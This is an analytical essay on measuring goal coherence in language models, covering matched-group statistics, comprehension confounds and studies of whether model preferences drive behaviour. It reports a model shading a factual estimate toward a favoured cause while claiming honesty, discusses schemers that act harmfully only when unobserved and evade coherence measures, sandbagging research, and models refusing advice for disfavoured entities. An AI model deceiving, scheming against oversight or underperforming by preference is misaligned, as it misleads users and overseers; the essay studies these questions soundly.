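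The same reasoning applies to models, with comprehension in place of reading level. When a large and a small model choose between the same options and the large one makes fewer cycles, better comprehension could be the reason, just as more reading could explain the difference between age groups. Researchers could instead give the large model longer and more complicated descriptions, until both models answer 90% of factual questions about their options correctly. If the large model still made fewer cycles, better comprehension, as measured by those questions, would not explain the difference.

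A null result would again be ambiguous. Comprehension might account for the whole difference between the models, or the large model might have steadier preferences but lose that advantage because the longer descriptions disturb its choices in some other way. Thousands of repeated answers would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

Developers can save copies of a large model during training, then compare a fully trained small model with the partly trained copy that has the same comprehension score. This comparison has no exact counterpart in studies of children, but the copy takes the place of the younger child. Both models can answer questions about identical options, so differences in how the options are described can't explain the result. However, the copy has had a different amount of training, which could affect its choices for reasons other than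 comprehension.

### Why matched groups drift apart

Matching also causes trouble when the groups come from populations with different averages. Suppose pupils at school A average 90 on a test and pupils at school B average 110, with the same spread. To get two equal groups, a researcher picks pupils from each school who scored 100.

These pupils are above average at school A, where some of them were lucky that day, and below average at school B, where some were unlucky. If scores from two sittings have a correlation of 0.8 within each school, a pupil's expected second score is 80% as far from the school average as the first. The pupils from A will therefore average 98 the second time, and those from B will average 102. Regression to the mean has produced a four-point gap between groups whose first scores were equal, without anyone learning or forgetting anything.

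Thorndike (1942), in *Regression Fallacies in the Matched Groups Experiment*, showed that the effect also creates differences on measures other than the one used for matching. Their size and direction depend on how far apart the populations are on both measures and how closely the measures correlate. If all the measures have the same spread, the expected gap between the matched groups is

D₂ − rD₁

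where D₁ is the gap between the schools on the matching test, D₂ is the gap on the second measure, and r is the correlation between the two within each school. The school averages in this invented example are 20 points apart on the matching test:

| Second measure | Average at A and B | Correlation (r) | Matched pupils from A | Matched pupils from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same test again | 90 and 110 | 0.8 | 98 | 102 |
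| Related test | 90 and 110 | 0.5 | 95 | 105 |
| Test on which the schools are equal | 100 and 100 | 0.5 | 105 | 95 |

In the last row, matching creates a difference where the schools have none, and it favours the pupils from the weaker school.

Adjusting for the matching score statistically, instead of selecting matched pupils, doesn't necessarily solve this. According to Kahneman (1965), an unreliable score doesn't systematically bias the adjustment as long as the groups don't differ much on it, but researchers usually want to match groups because they do differ. The Incidental Economist's *Methods (kinda)* quotes the statistician Donald Rubin recalling that the psychologist Donald Campbell called matching "sin itself" because of regression to the mean. Rubin disagreed at first but later realised that Campbell was objecting to matching on fallible test scores instead of true scores.

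Matching people on their true scores would still leave another problem. Meehl (1970), in *Nuisance variables and the ex post facto design*, criticised matching in studies where researchers can't assign people to groups, because making the groups equal on one characteristic can make them less equal on others. For example, poor children who have the same test scores as rich children may have had unusually good teachers or been unusually determined. Matching on scores may therefore produce groups that differ more in determination than poor and rich children usually do. Breaugh and Arnold, in *Controlling Nuisance Variables by Using a Matched-Groups Design*, built on work by Meehl and others and used simulations to demonstrate this problem, which they call systematic unmatching. They also point out that findings from matched groups may not generalise, since the matched people may not be typical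 of their populations.

### Matching models that can answer repeatedly

Running a model on each task many times greatly reduces the effect of luck on which tasks are chosen. Suppose a researcher wants tasks that a model solves half the time, and the available tasks are an equal mix of ones it solves 20%, 50% and 80% of the time. If the researcher runs each task four times and keeps those with exactly two successes, about 45% of the chosen tasks will have a true success rate of 20% or 80%. The model's error-incoherence on the chosen tasks would be about 0.42, rather than the 0.5 expected for tasks it solves half the time. If the researcher runs each task 40 times and keeps those with 16 to 24 successes, the share of wrongly chosen tasks falls to about 1%. Psychologists can't do this with people, who would remember the task after the first few attempts.

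Averaging repeated scores works less well for choosing models. If a model has a 50% chance on each of 200 questions, its score on a single run will typically be off by about 3.5 percentage points by chance, and averaging 25 runs reduces this to 0.7. But the 200 questions may happen to suit the model, perhaps because similar ones appeared in its training data, and more runs on the same questions don't remove that advantage. If a researcher picks a small model because it scored as well as a large one on those questions, the small model will probably do worse on new ones. To check the match, the researcher needs a second set of questions that wasn't used in the selection.

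Large and small models that match in comprehension are atypical, and testing them with new questions or more runs doesn't change that. A small model that really understands as much as a much larger one has probably had unusual training, such as learning from a larger model's answers. A large model that understands as little as a small one may be old or poorly trained. Matching on comprehension therefore selects pairs whose training differs more than it usually does between large and small models. If the large model in such a pair chooses more coherently, the reason could be its size or its training, and the result might not hold for ordinary models.

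## Is understanding a distortion to remove or a part of coherence?

A more capable model may choose more coherently because it understands the options better, because it has firmer goals, or both. A raw comparison of a small model with a large one combines the two effects.

### The total effect and the fixed-comprehension effect

The total effect of capability is the difference in coherence between a weak and a strong model, given how well each actually understands the options. The fixed-comprehension effect is the difference that would remain if both understood the options equally well.

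In this constructed example, a small and a large model both rank an apartment above a horse and a horse above a kayak. The values lie 1 apart for the small model and 1.5 apart for the large one. Poor reading adds noise of 2 to each comparison, and good reading adds noise of 1. Thurstone's formula then gives these cycle rates:

| Model | Poor reading | Good reading |
|---|---|---|
| Small (values 1 apart) | 15.6% | 4.1% |
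| Large (values 1.5 apart) | 8.8% | 0.6% |

If the small model reads poorly and the large one reads well, the total effect is a 15-point fall in the cycle rate, from 15.6% to 0.6%. If both read poorly, the large model's firmer preferences lower the rate by only 6.8 points, and if both read well, by 3.5. But firmer preferences remove a larger proportion of the cycles when both models read well (86%) than when both read poorly (44%). Researchers who report an effect at fixed comprehension therefore have to say at what level they fixed it and whether they mean points or proportions.

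Forecasting behaviour requires the total effect. A hospital that replaces a small model with a large one gets the large model's comprehension along with whatever goals it has, and wants to know how consistent the new model's decisions will be. Evaluating a claim about goals, such as the claim by Mazeika and colleagues that value systems emerge as models grow, requires the effect with comprehension held fixed.

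### Arguments for and against removing comprehension

The case for removing comprehension goes like this:

1. Goal coherence is the degree to which one stable set of goals explains what a system does.
2. A model that misreads an option and so picks the wrong one is confused about the facts. Its choice doesn't show that two of its goals conflict.
3. Weak models misread options more often than strong ones.
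4. A raw comparison therefore counts some of the weak model's confusion as conflict between goals, and researchers who want to learn about goals should remove it.

The argument depends most on the second premise, which assumes that the model has a ranking and the misreading hides it. We easily assume this about people. A shopper who picks up salt because the packet looks like sugar still wants sugar, and we can tell because she puts the salt back when she notices. Researchers often have no such evidence that a small model has a ranking.

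One argument for keeping understanding in a measure of coherence is that a misunderstanding can undo an agent's work as thoroughly as competing goals can. If an agent moves a file, misreads the folder's name and moves the file back, the result for the user is the same as if the agent had two competing goals. This is a good reason to include understanding in a measure of reliability, but not in a measure of goals, because the remedies differ. Clearer folder names would help the agent that misreads but not the agent with competing goals.

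Another argument against removal is that a model can't have preferences between options it can't represent. If it can't tell two tax policies apart, it has no hidden preference between them that better reading would uncover, and asking what it would choose if it understood them is asking about a different model. This argument is convincing for options that a model never grasps, but much less so for options that it usually grasps and sometimes misreads.

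A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* proposed two terms that help explain why both sides sound right. Relative coherence is how well an agent's parts work together compared with what small rearrangements of those parts could achieve. Absolute coherence is the ability to put many things together at all. In the commenter's example, someone who learns a textbook superficially can solve more problems than before, but the new knowledge connects less well with the rest of what they know, so their capability rises while their relative coherence falls. A model that can't read a text loses absolute coherence but need not lose relative coherence, because no small rearrangement of its parts would let it read the text.

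### A model that reads only English

Suppose a model reads English well and barely reads Icelandic. When researchers ask it in English to compare three options two at a time, its choices never form a cycle. When they ask in Icelandic, it picks at random and produces a cycle 25% of the time. If they choose the language of each question by coin flip, the rate is about 19%. This is higher than 12.5%, the average of the two rates, because one or two random answers out of three are often enough to create a cycle.

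Here the case for removal holds for the model's goals. The model's English answers show one ranking, and translating the Icelandic questions would restore it, so the cycles in its Icelandic answers came from confusion. The argument from consequences holds for behaviour, because an Icelandic user who lets the model choose will get random choices. The argument about representation fails, because the model can represent a kayak but doesn't recognise the Icelandic word for one.

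Now suppose another model answers at random in every language. Translating the questions doesn't recover a ranking, and the model may not have one. If researchers removed comprehension from the comparison, they would have nothing left to measure, and they shouldn't report that the model shares a larger model's preferences but is too confused to express them.

An aid to reading, such as a translation, can reveal an order that the model's misreading was hiding, but only if the aid changes nothing else about the model. Such an aid is hard to find.

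### Supplying the facts can change the preferences

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separated models' beliefs from their preferences. The researchers gave models descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or a childhood illness. Each model estimated the probability that the patient had the condition and, in a separate conversation, chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers then estimated the penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best explained the model's choices, given its own probabilities.

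For example, suppose the loss from a false alarm is 1, from a missed illness 4 and from a deferral 0.5. At a 10% probability of illness, the expected loss is 0.4 for ruling illness out, 0.5 for deferring and 0.9 for diagnosing it, so the model should rule it out. At 20%, the expected loss is 0.8 for both ruling illness out and diagnosing it, and still 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. A model that defers at 10% and rules illness out at 20% is inconsistent with these losses, even if both of its probabilities are accurate.

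Yamin and colleagues report how often each model's decision matched the best decision under the fitted costs. In some runs they added a probability to the prompt, either the model's own earlier estimate or a reference figure calculated from data.

| Model | No probability given | Own estimate given | Reference figure given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
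| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

GPT-5 looks more coherent with minimal reasoning than with high reasoning when the prompt gives no probability, but less coherent when it gives one. A researcher interested in the total effect of reasoning and a researcher who wants to hold beliefs fixed would therefore reach opposite conclusions about GPT-5. The baseline figures may overstate the coherence of some models, because in some settings those models deferred almost every time, and a policy that hardly varies is easy to match.

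Supplying the probability was meant to equalise the models' beliefs, but it also appeared to change their preferences. Every model became more consistent even when the prompt only repeated its own estimates, which gave it no new information. The fitted costs changed as well, as if the cost of deferring had risen relative to the cost of a mistake. Yamin and colleagues calculated how much each model should gain from the reference figures if its costs stayed the same, and these predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual gains. With costs fitted to the new decisions, the correlation was 0.75.

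### Selecting models with equal comprehension

Researchers could leave the prompts alone and compare only models that score equally on comprehension. But a small model that matches a large one has probably had different training, which can create a false effect of size. In this invented example, extra training raises both comprehension and coherence, while size raises comprehension and has no effect on coherence:

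| Model | Extra training | Comprehension | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | None | 60 | 50 |
| Small | Some | 70 | 60 |
| Small | A lot | 80 | 70 |
| Large | None | 80 | 50 |
| Large | Some | 90 | 60 |
| Large | A lot | 100 | 70 |

The small and large models have the same average coherence, 60, so the raw comparison correctly shows no effect of size. But at a comprehension score of 80, the small model scores 70 for coherence and the large one 50. Holding comprehension fixed makes large models look 20 points less coherent, because a small model can reach 80 only with a lot of extra training. A regression that adjusts for comprehension would produce the same error.

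Statisticians call a variable like comprehension a collider when two separate causes, here size and extra training, affect it. Fixing a collider makes its causes look related when they aren't. Researchers could avoid the problem by also holding extra training fixed, but companies rarely publish enough about it. Fixing comprehension can also bias the comparison the other way, making large models look more coherent than they are, if the extra training improved reading but made preferences less stable.

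A model's goals may affect its score on a comprehension test. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions and told them that the answer would decide where a donation went. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and a good cause would benefit if the estimate was below 40 million. In the summary of its reasoning, the estimate fell from 54 million to 52.6, 48 and 41 million, and the model insisted along the way that it was being honest. Its final answer was 36 million. Most of the models tested on such questions shifted their estimates to some degree.

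If a model's factual answers depend on its values, adjusting for those answers also removes some of the effect of its values. This is less of a problem for questions with an obvious answer, such as whether an option mentions a kayak, than for estimates that leave room for judgment.

### Errors from lack of ability and errors from propensity

The same problem arises with errors, because a weak model's consistent mistakes may come from poor ability rather than from its goals.

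In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM distinguishes bias caused by a lack of ability from bias caused by a lack of propensity, where the model isn't inclined to do the right thing. His example is the small networks that Hägele and colleagues trained to imitate an optimiser. Their bias is large because they miss the lowest point by a wide margin, but nobody thinks they are aiming for a different point. The broken model that gives the same answer to everything is an extreme case of bias caused by a lack of ability.

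Sohl-Dickstein replied that he found the distinction confusing, because a propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way and a lack of ability can cause one. He asked whether RobertM meant intention. He accepted that the broken model counts as coherent under the measure. RobertM had also called a rock coherent by this definition. Sohl-Dickstein said the measure is undefined for a rock until someone specifies a training objective and a way to compare what the rock does with what it should have done.

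Sohl-Dickstein is right that the formula doesn't distinguish the two kinds of bias, since both produce errors in a consistent direction. But they respond differently when the task becomes easier to understand. Suppose two bookkeeping models both understate a company's expenses by 5% every month. The first does so because it can't read handwritten receipts. The second can read them but leaves some out because its training rewarded reports of high profits. If the company types up its receipts, only the first model's error disappears. As models become more capable, the first kind of error should shrink by itself, while the second may persist and become harder to notice.

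Most of the bias in small models is probably due to lack of ability, so a steep fall in bias with size mostly shows that ability is improving. Extrapolating that fall is therefore a poor way to estimate how much bias would remain in a system that could do nearly anything it was inclined to do.

### A wrong training objective

Hägele and colleagues split bias differently, into the average gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. Suppose a company wants replies of 100 words, but a flaw in its training rewards replies of 130. A weak model's replies average 150 words with a standard deviation of 50, and a strong model's average 132 with a standard deviation of 10.

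| Model | Gap to training objective | Gap between objective and intention | Error-incoherence against the objective | Error-incoherence against the intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20 words | 30 words | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Strong | 2 words | 30 words | 0.96 | 0.09 |

The strong model's variance is 100. Measured against the training objective, its squared bias is 4, so its error-incoherence is 100/104, or about 0.96. Measured against the intention, its squared bias is 32² = 1,024, so its error-incoherence is 100/1,124, or about 0.09. The strong model therefore looks almost completely incoherent when judged by the training objective and almost completely coherent when judged by the intention, and greater capability moves the two scores in opposite directions.

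Hägele and colleagues believe that their own tasks had no meaningful flaw of this kind, which is plausible for exam questions with sound answer keys. Their experiments therefore don't show how such a flaw would affect error-incoherence as models grow. They worry that errors from such a flaw would come to dominate as models become more capable, because the other sources of error would go to zero. Their forecast of failures that resemble industrial accidents thus depends on developers choosing the right objective. In his reply to RobertM, Sohl-Dickstein made the same exception for models that developers train directly towards a goal that harms people's interests.

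This split doesn't settle the dispute about ability and propensity, because a model can miss its training objective for either reason. A commenter on RobertM's post mentioned an agent in a platform game that was trained to get a coin but learned to move right instead. The agent had the skill to get the coin, but it had learned a different goal. Its consistent failure counts towards the same part of the bias as the failures of a network that is too small to follow the optimiser's path.

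### Can the measure detect a schemer?

RobertM also objects that the Hot Mess paper nearly rules out deceptive schemers, AIs that hide their real goals until they can safely pursue them, by assumption. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, arguing that a schemer fits neatly under failures dominated by bias because it will consistently achieve an outcome its developers don't want.

That classification is correct, but a schemer that behaves well under observation may never show the relevant behaviour in a test. Suppose a model fails at random 2% of the time on each of 9,990 ordinary tasks, and always does something harmful on ten other tasks where it expects not to be caught. A test of only the ordinary tasks gives an error-incoherence of 0.98. Including all ten harmful tasks lowers it only to 0.93, so the model's rare mistakes would still look nearly all random to a researcher. This is because the measure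 weights failures by their frequency and doesn't account for how much damage they do.

A commenter who defended the measure also considered an AI that picks a new objective at random each time it acts. That AI would score as incoherent too, but it would keep abandoning what it had started, so it would flail despite having the skill to succeed.

RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein disagree less about theory than it seems. Hägele and colleagues note that systems that optimise one fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, which roughly means that a randomly picked system would practically never be one. RobertM, quoting Claude Opus 4.5, answered that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, and that training is far from a random pick. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said this was the point, since developers have to work hard to get any such property. They still disagree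 about whether the work that makes models good at long tasks also makes their remaining errors more consistent.

### Do orderly preferences motivate a model?

Larger models might still choose more coherently even if researchers removed every distortion, for example by dropping models with strong position bias, as Wang and colleagues did, and by testing comprehension separately. The preference order in those choices would show a goal only if it also guided what the models do outside the choice test.

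Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first had each model choose between outcomes in four areas, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. Rankings fitted to these choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every case. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum account of the experiment, reports that the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa well above people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims well above Christians.

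The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate from Chinese, as entries in a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. For each pair of entries, one prompt named an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other an outcome from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two entries without knowing which was which. Zhou and Ackerman ran three other comparisons with the same kind of judging:

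| Comparison | Share of wins for the first kind of entry | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| With an appeal for effort against without | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Preferred outcomes didn't reliably improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while appeals for effort did so in 25. Zhou and Ackerman also found that larger gaps between the two outcomes in a model's ranking made no difference, nor did letting models reason before writing essays. The models had room to improve, because appeals for effort easily beat the ordinary prompt, but high-ranked outcomes produced no better work than that prompt. The interval for the main result still allows a small effect, up to a win rate of about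 54%.

The result shows that a stable ranking needn't act as an incentive. The models may not care about the outcomes they rank, which is how Zhou and Ackerman interpret it. Or they may care but have learned to do equally good work whoever benefits, like a nurse who gives the same care to patients whose politics she dislikes. The appeal for effort made incident reports about 66 words longer on average, but this doesn't help decide between the two interpretations, because the models may have followed the appeal as an instruction about style.

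The harmful outcomes complicate both readings. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. The models did worse work for these causes, even with refusals excluded, so some consequences do affect how well a model works.

### Where preferences do predict behaviour

Stated preferences predict behaviour better when the behaviour is itself a choice between options. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured how five unnamed frontier models ranked 72 entities that a user might donate to. Rankings built from paired choices agreed closely with rankings that the models wrote out directly, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. The researchers then checked whether the rankings predicted what the models did in separate conversations:

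| Behaviour | Link with the model's ranking |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two entities to support | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Advice on dividing $100,000 | 0.80 to 0.91 in all five |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred entities in all five (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Accuracy on a reading test that earned donations | Slightly higher for preferred entities in two models, the opposite in one, no clear link in two |
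| Complex tasks that require many actions | No evidence of a link |

The correlations in the advice results are less impressive than they look, because asking a model which charity to recommend is close to asking which it prefers. The prompt for paired choices also told the models that the decision was subjective, which may have given them permission to use their own preferences. The refusals are better evidence, since nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute were looking for a precondition of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). They found it in the models' advice, but not consistently in how well the models performed tasks. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so they might have missed a model that acts on its preferences only after thinking about them.

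Betley and colleagues provide the strongest evidence on the other side. They asked models to pick at random between two leisure activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had said they preferred, and models stayed biased even when they had a tool that let them choose randomly. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Zhou and Ackerman looked for this kind of effect in writing tasks and didn't find it. Betley and colleagues caution that many of the biases are small, and that a model without a bias may have no preference between the two cases.

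Preferences fitted to one kind of choice can also fail to predict another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions and used them to predict the last round of several games, when there were no later moves to plan for. The predictions differed from what the models did, most consistently in how much money the models won for themselves. In the medical experiment by Yamin and colleagues, the costs models said they would use matched only 24% to 60% of their decisions, while the costs fitted to their decisions matched 61% to 82%. This comparison favours the fitted costs because the researchers estimated them from those same decisions.

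An orderly preference ranking is weak evidence that a model has goals, whether the model is less or more capable. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, the fitted ranking predicted 93.6% of held-out choices for Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters and 95.6% for Qwen3.6 Plus. But neither model wrote reliably better when the prize was something it ranked highly.
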